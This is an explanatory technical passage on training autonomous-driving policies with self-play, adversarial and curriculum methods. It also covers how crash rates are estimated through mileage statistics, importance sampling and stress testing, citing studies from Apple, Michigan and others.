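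In self-play, every car in the simulator runs a version of the policy. Dangerous situations arise without anyone designing them, because early versions drive badly and many of them share the same roads. Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play on a very large scale in 2025. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving per hour on one eight-processor machine, and the policy drove 1.6 billion km in training. That is about 11 times the average distance American drivers cover for each death. To check realism, they tested the policy among recorded human drivers, and it outperformed earlier methods even though it had never used their data. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but only in simulation.

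When copies of one policy train together, they can learn driving habits that people don't share. For example, they might cross a junction through half-second gaps because the other cars reliably hold their speed. Dangerous situations also become rarer as the policy improves, so engineers have to keep worse drivers in the training traffic.

A generative world model is trained on recorded scenes and produces new ones, often as video. NVIDIA advertises models that let developers change the weather or add obstacles with text prompts, and claims that they produce "unlimited novel situations". Developers can check a world model by giving it the first second of a recording that was not in its training data and comparing its continuation with what happened. But recordings contain almost no crashes, so the model has the least training data for the moments that matter most. If that data shows thousands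 of cars braking in time and none failing to, the model may generate a car that brakes harder than any tyre allows.

*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes researchers from Huawei, uses synthesized dangerous interactions for *post-training*, which is further training of a policy that has already learned from recordings. On a benchmark built from the nuPlan data set, the paper reports larger gains from this method than from adding more recorded driving. In an industrial simulator, the method cut the collision rate by 45.5%. The trained policy also drove about 200 km on real roads without a disengagement, in which the human driver has to take over. The true rate could still be as high as one disengagement per 67 km, so the evidence about rare dangers comes almost entirely from simulation.

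### An adversarial training loop

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, describe a complete loop, tested in the MetaDrive simulator with traffic from the Waymo Open Motion data set. The learner controls acceleration and steering, and each episode is a nine-second scene. The loop runs for a million simulation steps:

1. The program picks one of 382 training recordings, or an attack that it generated earlier from one of them.
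2. It decides at random whether to create a new attack. The probability is $\min(0.9,\; 1.8\,t/T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total. It rises from zero to 90% by the halfway point and stays there.
3. For a new attack, a trajectory-forecasting network looks at the first second of the scene and proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle.
4. The program multiplies three probabilities for each path: that the vehicle would take it, that the learner would respond with a particular path of its own, and that the two paths would collide. It keeps the path with the highest product.
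5. The learner drives the scene with that path in place. The TD3 algorithm then updates its weights.
6. Every 25,000 steps, another network predicts how likely the current policy is to get through each stored scene, and the program starts to pick the difficult ones more often.

The first probability in step 4 keeps the attacks plausible. Suppose the forecasting network assigns a probability of 30% to a normal lane change, 2% to a cut-in 5 m ahead and 0.1% to a swerve into the learner's side, and these maneuvers have a 1%, 40% and 100% chance of causing a collision, respectively. The products are 0.003, 0.008 and 0.001, so the program selects the cut-in. Without the first probability, it would select the swerve.

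### Why crash-seeking attackers produce unavoidable crashes

In the earlier example, a car doing 15 m/s cuts in front of a learner doing 20 m/s. If the learner takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 4.1 m to avoid contact. A 5 m gap leaves 0.9 m to spare, but with a 3 m gap the learner can't avoid contact by braking.

Suppose the current policy crashes in 40% of cut-ins that leave a 5 m gap and in all of those that leave 3 m. An attacker that scores one point per crash averages 0.4 at 5 m and 1 at 3 m, so it learns to leave 3 m. As the policy improves at 5 m, the attacker's average there falls while its average at 3 m stays at 1, which increases its incentive to choose cases where a crash is unavoidable.

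A hopeless case teaches the learner nothing about how to respond. If every action $a$ leads to the same return $R$, the expected gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\,R \;=\; R\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) \;=\; R\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0 .$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so no change to the weights can improve the result. The learner can still raise its return by avoiding the situations in which attacks happen. Suppose an overtake earns 2 points, a crash loses 100, and the attacker forces a crash in 30% of training overtakes. Each overtake loses about 30 points on average, so the policy learns to stay behind slow lorries. If such a crash happens once in a million real overtakes, the expected loss on the road is only 0.0001 points per overtake.

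Even a small share of unsolvable paths can cause this problem, because the attacker chooses the worst of many. Mei and colleagues found that 4% of their forecasting network's paths were unsolvable before they corrected it. If those paths were spread at random, a set of 32 would contain at least one 72% of the time. They probably cluster in a few scenes, so the real figure is likely lower.

### Keeping attacks survivable

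The remedy is to let the attacker make the learner fail only where some other driver could have succeeded. Mei and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J(\pi_\theta, \phi')\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi}\, J(\pi, \phi') \ge \delta ,$$

where $\psi$ stands for the attacker's weights, $\phi'$ is the altered scene, $J$ is the expected return and $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable return. The learner $\pi_\theta$ should do badly, but the best possible policy must still do well.

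A *feasibility limit* enforces this by blocking attacks that leave no way out. In the example, it would reject any cut-in closer than 4.1 m. Mei and colleagues cite FREA, a 2024 method that keeps attackers within an estimated feasible region. Their own method changes the attacker's habits. They run a rule-based expert driver through the altered scenes and count a scene as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route. They then pair a solvable path $w$ with an unsolvable one $l$ from the same scene and train the forecasting network to minimize

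$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{G(w)}{G_0(w)} - \beta \log \frac{G(l)}{G_0(l)} \right).$$

Here $G$ gives the network's current probability for a path, $G_0$ gives its probability before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.05. The loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the solvable path and halves that of the unsolvable one, the loss falls to 0.659. When all the paths in a scene are unsolvable, the method prefers the one on which the expert gets further.

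This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained dangerous by that measure.

The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scene is solvable, partly because it has access to every other vehicle's future path. In the 3 m cut-in, it could start braking half a second before the other car moved across. By then it would have slowed to 16 m/s and widened the gap to 4 m, enough to escape easily. The method would count the scene as solvable, although a learner that can react only to what it observes would crash. The expert can also fail where a better driver would succeed, because it responds to threats only by braking or accelerating and has no rule for swerving. Engineers could reduce the first error by giving the expert only the information that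 the learner has.

### Matching the difficulty to the learner

A solvable attack can still be too easy to teach anything. A *curriculum* controls the order or frequency of training cases so that their difficulty suits the learner. Mei and colleagues sample each scene in proportion to $1-\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that the current policy succeeds. If three scenes have predicted success rates of 95%, 50% and 10%, the program picks them about 3%, 34% and 62% of the time.

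This formula makes the solvability check essential, because an unsolvable scene has a predicted success rate of zero and would have the highest weight for as long as it stayed in the library. A weight of $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ would be less vulnerable to this problem, since it would be zero for a scene with no chance of success. With this weight, the sampling rates for the three scenes would be 12%, 65% and 23%.

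The network predicts failure using the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, and its actions and expected returns in states that an earlier version of the policy reached in the same scene. In the 10% of cases where the network was most confident of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Leaving out the 149 standard situations lowered this only to 87.4%, so most of the useful information came from the scene itself.

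The researchers tested the trained policies on 98 recordings that they had kept out of the policy's training:

| Training cases | Crash rate, ordinary scenes | Crash rate, attacks | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Steps to a crash rate below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.7% | Not reached |
| Crash-seeking attacker | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.7% | 950,000 |
| Solvable attacks, picked at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.8% | 693,000 |
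| Solvable attacks with the curriculum | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.3% | 564,000 |

The full method needed 59% as many steps as the crash-seeking version. In relative terms, its crash rate was 26% lower in ordinary scenes but only 12% lower in attacks.

The saving in steps is uncertain because the crash-seeking version finished training with a crash rate of 15.95%, just below the 16% threshold. A 17% threshold might have given a much smaller saving. The fall in the crash rate doesn't depend on the threshold, but it was only 4.2 percentage points, or about four of the 98 test scenes. The standard deviations between training runs were 1.3 and 1.8 points, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Predicting the policy's current ability also seems to have mattered, since curricula based on fixed difficulty scores or past results had crash rates of 14.7% and 14.9%, about the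 same as random picking.

### Attacking more than collisions

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) criticizes crash-seeking attackers for a different reason. The learner's reward usually covers progress, comfort and staying on the road as well as collisions. An attacker that looks only for collisions won't find a situation that makes the car leave the road, so the learner can become good at avoiding one kind of crash and stay weak elsewhere. The paper's method, ADV-0, therefore has the attacker minimize the learner's whole return. It also limits how far the attacks can drift from normal traffic. The ideal attacker chooses path $Y$ with probability

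$$P^*(Y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau},$$

where $P_{\text{traffic}}$ is the probability of the path in normal traffic, $J$ is the learner's expected return and $\tau$ is a temperature that the engineers choose.

Suppose the neighbouring car stays in its lane 90% of the time, cuts in 9% of the time and swerves dangerously 1% of the time, and that the learner's returns in these cases are 10, 4 and −10. At a temperature of 5, the attacker chooses these paths 52%, 17% and 31% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it chooses the swerve 99% of the time, so the learner trains on almost nothing else. The temperature therefore controls how varied the training is.

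ADV-0 updates the attacker against the latest version of the learner, because a fixed attacker would keep probing weaknesses the learner has already fixed. The paper reports better performance in unseen dangerous situations for both learned policies and motion planners. But its attacker still gains most from an unavoidable crash, and only the link to normal traffic limits it. Mei and colleagues point out that a path can be plausible for the other driver and still leave the learner no reasonable way to avoid a collision.

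### Learning from near misses as well as crashes

Engineers can also change the attacker's objective. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains the attacker and the driver in turn and pushes the attacker towards near misses. It draws on research on human learning, which suggests that people learn well from a slightly more capable partner. An attacker that the driver only just escapes is closer to such a partner than one that always wins.

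In a 2026 *Nature Communications* study, researchers from the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University argue for training on near misses. Henry Liu, the Michigan researcher behind the curse-of-rarity paper, told University of Michigan Engineering that training works better with both crashes and near misses, because a near miss shows a vehicle getting through a dangerous situation without crashing.

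Crash data alone can make a behavior look more dangerous than it is, because they omit the times it did not lead to a crash. Suppose a policy meets 20,000 similar hazards and crashes in 20 of them, close to the thousand-to-one ratio of near misses to crashes that Liu reports. If it brakes late before 15 of the crashes and early before five, late braking looks three times as dangerous. But if it brakes late in 15,000 of the hazards and early in 5,000, it crashes once per 1,000 hazards either way. Training it to brake earlier would not reduce crashes, and finding this out requires data on the near misses.

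The study also addresses what Liu calls the *seesaw problem*, in which engineers train the policy on variations of one failure and then another side of the same problem, or a completely new one, appears. This happens because one set of weights controls the car in every situation. Suppose a policy crashes in 10 of 1,000 cut-in tests and 5 of 1,000 merging tests. Training on cut-ins might make the car brake sooner, which would reduce cut-in crashes to 2 but raise merging crashes to 14 because the car now brakes in the middle of merges. Total crashes would rise from 15 to 16. Near misses may help because they include manoeuvres that already work, so training can reinforce those manoeuvres while it corrects the failures. To detect a seesaw, engineers can keep every failure they have fixed in a permanent test set and report results for each type separately.

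According to University of Michigan Engineering, tests at Mcity, the university's test track for automated vehicles, showed a 90% improvement in safety performance. Its announcement elsewhere gives the figure as "up to 90%", and doesn't define safety performance, name the policy used for comparison or give the number of test runs. Without the number of runs, readers can't judge how precise the figure is. If crashes fell from ten to one in equal numbers of runs, the true reduction could be only 30%, while a fall from 1,000 to 100 would put it between about 88% and 92%. The missing baseline also prevents comparison with the 26% reduction from the curriculum study. The team released the training code as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), so other researchers can examine it.

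### How the training fails and which tests reveal it

A policy that trains mostly on emergencies can forget how to drive normally. In the loop above, at least 90% of the episodes in the second half of training contain an attack. The policy's crash rate in ordinary scenes still fell, perhaps because each attack changes only one vehicle's path. Other designs may make the policy worse at ordinary driving. Engineers can check for this by running every new version of the policy on a fixed set of ordinary recordings kept out of training. The set has to be large, because with only 98 scenes a single extra crash raises the rate by about one percentage point.

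Overfitting to one attacker is harder to notice because the test results look good. A policy trained against an attacker that always cuts in from the left may learn to watch the left lane, and it will then score well in tests with the same attacker. Engineers should test it against an attacker built by a different method and against real near misses from fleet logs. If the crash rate is much higher in these tests, the policy has overfitted to the attacker it trained against.

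*Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) describes searching for failures of a simulated adaptive cruise control and retraining the policies on them. The researchers then tested the third generation of policies on 1,000 unseen cases with a time to collision below five seconds. The cases came from three search methods applied to all the policies, so no policy faced only the failures found in its own driving. All three methods can still miss the same dangers, so real near misses are a useful addition.

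Crash rates alone can make an overly cautious policy look safe. In the curriculum study, picking scenes by a fixed difficulty score gave nearly the same crash rate as picking them at random (14.7% against 14.8%), but the policy completed only 74.5% of the route instead of 77.8%. Excessive caution could explain this, but so could leaving the road more often. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes another possible cause of caution. An expert takes over during training whenever the policy's own risk estimate is high, which makes learning safer but, according to the paper, may make early training more conservative.

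Engineers can test whether a policy is too timid by pairing each dangerous scene with a harmless one that begins the same way. For example, a neighbouring car drifts towards the line in both scenes, then cuts in during the first and straightens up in the second. A good policy prepares for a cut-in both times but brakes hard only when the car cuts in. A policy that brakes hard in both scenes, or waits behind a slow vehicle when the next lane is free, has learned to avoid traffic situations it should be able to handle.

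The last failure is that the policy misjudges how common danger is. Suppose one neighbouring car in 1,000 is about to cut in dangerously in ordinary traffic, but in training half of them are. If 90% of the dangerous cars drift towards the line before cutting in, and 5% of the harmless ones also drift, a drifting car is dangerous 95% of the time in training but 2% of the time on the road. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating danger makes a policy overcautious, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. A curriculum can also cause underestimation if its simulated drivers almost never do something that real ones do regularly.

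Engineers can measure this distortion with the network that estimates the return during training. Every attack in the loop has the same first second as the ordinary recording, so the network's input during that second doesn't show which version will follow. If an uneventful scene scores 10 points, a crash scores −100 and 10% of training scenes end in a crash, the network's estimate will settle at about −1. If the policy then scores close to 10 in nearly all held-out ordinary scenes, the gap between those scores and the estimate shows how much the network overestimates the danger. Reweighting can correct the estimate by making each attack count for less, in proportion to how much more often it appears in training than on the road. The policy still practises every attack, but reweighting requires a reliable figure for how often such events happen in real traffic.

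## Measuring a very small crash rate

Engineers also need to know how often the finished car will crash in ordinary traffic. They can drive it and count crashes, but measuring the rate of fatal crashes this way takes enormous distances. Researchers have therefore built simulations in which crashes happen far more often than in real traffic, and they correct the results for the difference.

### What event-free miles prove

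Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash. If the true rate is $p$ per mile and each mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After one million clean miles, the true rate could still be three per million miles, about 270 times the rate at which people die on US roads. To bring the limit down to the 2025 US figure of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs $3/(1.10 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 270 million clean miles. One crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, and matching their rate takes slightly more clean miles.

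Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death. After one death the limit rises to $4.7/n$, and the fleet needs about 430 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out the mileage for three kinds of claim. They used human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

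| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Detecting an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. These figures assume that the human death rate is fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Rates of injuries and minor crashes can be measured much sooner, so comparisons with fleets such as Waymo's rely heavily on them.

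The choice of 100 cars is open to challenge. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be in public use, and at the fatality rate of human drivers, about 96 people would die while the fleet collected the data.

Regulators could instead let the fleet grow in stages. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, her testimony to Congress, Kalra (2017) suggested allowing a small number of exemptions from vehicle standards at first and raising the cap once the cars had proved safe. The cap at the time was 2,500 vehicles a year per exemption. If 2,500 cars each drove as much as those in the mailing-list example, they could cover 3.9 million miles in three months but would need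 almost 18 years to cover 275 million. A pilot of that size can therefore provide early evidence about injuries but very little about deaths.

Developers sometimes count disengagements instead of crashes because disengagements happen more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car on quiet roads can easily build up miles without a disengagement. They also doubt that the usual relationship between near-accidents and accidents holds in difficult, rare cases.

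### The billion-hour target and software changes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to confirm their target of one death per billion hours. This is a minimum, because a fleet that exactly meets the target has a 37% chance of driving that far without a death, and one with three times the permitted rate still has a 5% chance. At 95% confidence, the $3/n$ rule requires 90 billion miles without a death, which would take RAND's 100 cars about 4,100 years.

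They add that if a single line of planning code changes, the testing must start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. That is too strict for some changes. Imagine the old and new versions making the same trip in identical traffic. Until they choose different actions, everything that happens is the same. The new version can therefore add crashes only on trips where the two versions differ:

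$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \delta c ,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of trips on which they differ and $c$ is the new version's probability of crashing on such a trip. Suppose they differ on one trip in 1,000 and engineers will accept an added risk of $10^{-8}$ per trip. They then need to show that $c$ is at most $10^{-5}$, which takes about 300,000 crash-free trips of the kind where the versions differ. Without the earlier evidence, they would need 300 million trips to establish the same limit.

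Engineers can estimate $\delta$ by running the new software on recordings of the old version's trips. Each recording is accurate until the two versions first act differently, because until then the surrounding traffic has nothing new to react to. But a kind of difference that never appears in a million recorded trips could still occur three times per million trips. If it always caused a crash, the added risk would be 300 times the limit. Engineers therefore also need to show from the code when the change can take effect, for example only inside tunnels.

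A retrained neural network usually fails these conditions. Training changes many of its weights at once, so its output may differ slightly in almost every situation and $\delta$ is close to 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are essentially right about a policy that engineers can judge only by its driving record.

Evidence about unchanged parts of the car is easier to keep when the policy changes. The proof for a shield still holds, although a worse policy relies on the shield more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that about $10^5$ hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate their sensing design. This is plausible if two sensing systems fail independently. After $10^5$ failure-free hours, the upper limit on each system's failure rate is $3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, so the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most about $10^{-9}$. If 1% of failures at that rate affected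 both systems, the joint rate would be $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or 300 times the target.

### Importance sampling

Simulation avoids the danger of road testing, but counting crashes still takes a long time. If each run ends in a crash with probability $p$, the relative error of an estimate from $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. For a 10% error, engineers need about 100 crashes, which takes about $10^8$ runs at $p = 10^{-6}$.

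Importance sampling means simulating dangerous events more often than they occur and reweighting the results to recover the true rate. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a run, such as the other drivers' choices. Let $P(x)$ be its probability in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. If $1_A(x)$ equals 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then

$$p = \sum_x 1_A(x)\,P(x) = \sum_x 1_A(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) .$$

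The last sum is an average over runs of the altered simulation, so engineers can estimate $p$ by adding the weights $W = P/q$ of the runs that crash and dividing by the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every sequence that can end in a crash.

For example, suppose a car crashes only after a certain kind of cut-in, which occurs on one trip in 10,000 and causes a crash 1% of the time. The true crash probability is $10^{-6}$ per trip. If the simulation includes the cut-in on every trip and otherwise leaves traffic unchanged, the car crashes on 1% of runs, each with a weight of $10^{-4}$. About 100 crashes in 10,000 runs give

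$$\frac{100 \times 10^{-4}}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6} .$$

The relative error is again about 10%, but with only $10^4$ runs instead of $10^8$. This is the ideal case because every crash has the same weight. The variance per run is $E_q[1_A W^2] - p^2$, so a few crashes with very large weights can make the estimate unreliable even if the simulation produces many crashes.

### When the sampler misses a kind of crash

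Now suppose only half of the car's crashes follow cut-ins. The other half involve pedestrians hidden behind parked vans, which the altered simulation never includes. Each type of crash has a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per trip. If the simulation produces 100 cut-in crashes in 10,000 runs, each with a weight of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the estimate is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, with a 95% interval from about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

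The true rate is $10^{-6}$, ten standard errors above the estimate. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong number, because the interval accounts only for random variation in the crashes the sampler can produce.

Giving the missing crashes a tiny probability satisfies the mathematical condition but hardly helps in practice. If the sampler produced the pedestrian crash once in ten million runs, an experiment of 10,000 runs would have a 0.1% chance of including one. That crash would have a weight of 5 and would raise the estimate about a thousandfold. The estimate would be correct on average, but almost every experiment would give half the true rate. Engineers need another way to look for the missing crashes.

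### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a program to find the most probable way for a system to fail. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles in 2018. At each step, the program chooses disturbances such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor reading. It seeks the sequence that maximizes

$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among those that end in a crash, where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the current situation. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program favors a plausible mistake over a bizarre one. A large penalty for runs that end without a crash keeps it looking for failures.

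The most probable single failure may account for only a small share of all crashes. Suppose a swerve by another driver causes a crash with probability $10^{-5}$ per trip, and there are 100 different ways a hidden pedestrian can cause a crash, each with probability $10^{-6}$. A search for the most probable failure returns the swerve, although hidden pedestrians account for 91% of the crashes. The share of search runs that end in a crash doesn't measure the crash rate on the road, because the search program has learned to cause crashes.

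A search is still useful alongside importance sampling. If the search finds a crash involving a hidden pedestrian and the sampler has never produced one, engineers know that the estimate is incomplete. If the search finds nothing new, the estimate may still be incomplete because both methods may have missed the same kind of crash.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained traffic both to find failures and to estimate their frequency. To find failures, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car and received a reward of 20 points for each crash. In one resulting case, three vehicles closed in around the test car from different sides. This case reveals a weakness but doesn't show how often real drivers would do the same by chance. To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues had to change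 what the network controlled, its reward and how they collected its training data.

### Dense reinforcement learning, step by step

Researchers had used importance sampling to test automated cars before, for instance on lane changes in 2016, but those methods worked mainly for short encounters with few vehicles. Feng and colleagues extended it to longer drives by training the other traffic:

1. They build a traffic model from recordings of human driving. Every tenth of a second, it gives the probability that each vehicle will choose one of 31 accelerations or change lanes to the left or right.
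2. At each step, a formula estimates whether a crash could happen within about a second. It identifies the most threatening vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre.
3. A neural network chooses the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.1% and 99.9%. All the other vehicles continue to drive naturally.
4. The simulator multiplies the ratios of natural to altered probability over the whole run. If the car crashes, the product is the weight of the crash.
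5. Training penalizes crashes with large weights, because they add most to the variance. It uses only the critical moments and links each one directly to the next. On a 400 m stretch of two-lane motorway, this removes 99.78% of the time steps.
6. The tests run until the 90% confidence interval extends no more than 30% on either side of the estimated crash rate.

The network has to intervene sparingly because a run's weight is the product of the ratios from each step. Suppose a cut-in has a natural probability of 0.1% and the network raises it to 50%. If the vehicle cuts in, the run's weight falls by a factor of 500. If it doesn't, the weight roughly doubles. Twenty such steps without a cut-in would multiply the weight by about a million, and any crash in that run would dominate the estimate.

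The source of the training data matters as well. The reward for each run is

$$r(x) = -1_A(x)\,W_{\pi}(x)\,W_{b}(x) ,$$

where $W_\pi$ is the weight under the network being trained and $W_b$ the weight under the policy that collects the data. If the network collects its own data, it can avoid large penalties by no longer producing the crashes that would incur them. Feng and colleagues found that the raw crash rate then rose during training, which looks like progress, while the estimated crash rate came out too low. They therefore collected the data with a fixed policy that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments. The same crashes kept appearing in the data, and the network could reduce their penalties only by making them more likely.

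### Savings in simulation and on test tracks

Feng and colleagues tested simulated cars on motorways and a German roundabout. They also tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti and on the urban track at Mcity in Ann Arbor. The table compares the number of tests needed for the same precision:

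| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, Ypsilanti | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400 m road, the raw crash rate was about 20,000 times higher than in natural traffic, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

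Feng and colleagues checked the accuracy of the weighted estimate by running 234 million natural-traffic tests on the same road. They measured a crash rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$, which matched the estimate within the precision of the two experiments. That rate corresponds to only about 37 crashes, which gives the benchmark a relative error of about 16%, so a 20% bias in the new method could easily have gone unnoticed.

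The savings were much larger on the test tracks because Feng and colleagues used simplified traffic models there. Their full models would still have required around 10,000 laps. The Lincoln drove on a real track, but the surrounding vehicles were virtual, and the simulator sent their positions to the car by radio. The tests therefore covered the car's planning and physical response, but not whether its cameras and laser scanner would detect another vehicle.

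Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* reports a 1,000-fold saving in its headline, but its text reports a 99.99% cut in test miles, which is a 10,000-fold saving. The simulation results are closer to the headline figure. In all of these tests, the saving applies only after the network has been trained, which used 500 processor cores.

The same Michigan group later added a more realistic traffic model, assessed complete driving software, and applied the approach to training. Because most of the work comes from this one group, an independent check of its crash estimates would be valuable.

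### Making simulated traffic crash at the right rate

Importance sampling can't correct a wrong traffic model. If real drivers make a dangerous cut-in on one trip in 5,000 but the model's rate is one in 10,000, the estimated rate of crashes from these cut-ins will be half the true rate, and the confidence interval won't reflect the error.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou et al., 2023) addressed this with a traffic simulator called NeuralNDE. It models a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. A neural network uses the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement to predict what each will do next. Trained almost entirely on normal driving, the network produced far too many crashes on its own.

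A second network therefore corrects predicted crashes by moving the vehicles apart, but the simulator deliberately lets a small share of crashes happen. Yan and colleagues set this share by repeated adjustment:

$$a_{i+1} = a_i \,\frac{c_{\text{real}}}{c_i} ,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of predicted crashes the simulator allows in round $i$, $c_i$ the resulting crash rate and $c_{\text{real}}$ the observed one. If allowing 10% of them produces a crash rate five times too high, the next round allows 2%. They then adjust the share separately for each type of crash.

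The finished simulator produced $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per km, against $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$ observed at the roundabout. The 3% difference shows that the calibration worked, but it is weak evidence that the simulator can predict crashes, because the developers tuned it to match the observed rate. The match in crash types is weak evidence for the same reason. The realistic near-miss distances and post-encroachment times are better evidence, since the crash calibration didn't target them directly. A stronger test would use the simulator to predict the crash rate at a roundabout whose crash records the developers hadn't used.

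The recordings also show people reacting to other people, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may behave differently around an automated car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly object that a simulator may be accurate for one policy and wrong for the next. In their example, a policy confuses human drivers once in a hundred million times, and the simulator would miss this risk, which is ten times their target. Importance sampling can't find the resulting crashes because no sequence in the simulated traffic leads to them.

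Engineers can look for such mismatches by comparing how real and simulated drivers react to the new policy, such as how hard the driver behind brakes when the automated car hesitates at a junction. But after a million such encounters without an unexpected reaction, the true rate of unexpected reactions could still be three in a million. Engineers can therefore use real driving to find common errors in the simulator, but not to validate it at one death per billion hours. The objection matters less when they are looking for a large difference, such as the car crashing hundreds of times as often as people do.

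### The Michigan two-part test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside organisation test cars in two ways before large-scale deployment. The *Driver Licensing Test* checks basic skills in known situations, and the *Driving Intelligence Test* estimates a crash rate in continuous traffic. The paper includes the basic test because, according to a study it cites, more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

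The licensing test has 14 scenarios, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing the road, chosen to represent 71.5% of crashes in the ODD. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded each test case by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. High-risk cases require braking as hard as the hardest 1% of recorded human responses. The test leaves out cases that would need harder braking than any recorded driver used. The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision fails the whole test. Three attempts can still miss an intermittent fault, since a car that crashes in a case 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing it.

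In simulation, a newer version of the driving software, Autoware.Universe, passed six of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's table, but eight according to its introduction. The software avoided pedestrians in all 50 cases at marked crossings but hit them in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away at the start, but the car braked late and at no more than 2.5 m/s².

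For the intelligence test, the software drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity among vehicles that sometimes made dangerous manoeuvres. After reweighting, its crash rate was $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan average about one reported crash every 330,000 miles. People don't report every crash, so the comparison makes the software look somewhat worse than it is. Underreporting can't explain a thousandfold difference, but it could change the conclusion for a car whose crash rate is close to the human rate.

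The traffic model behind this test had a human crash rate of $2.93 \times 10^{-6}$ per mile, compared with $3.00 \times 10^{-6}$ in the records. The model builds on the same group's earlier methods, so calibration probably explains much of this match too. The Autoware result also provides little evidence of how well the method measures very small rates, because Autoware crashed once every 330 miles. At that rate, plain simulation would reach a 10% error after about 33,000 miles.

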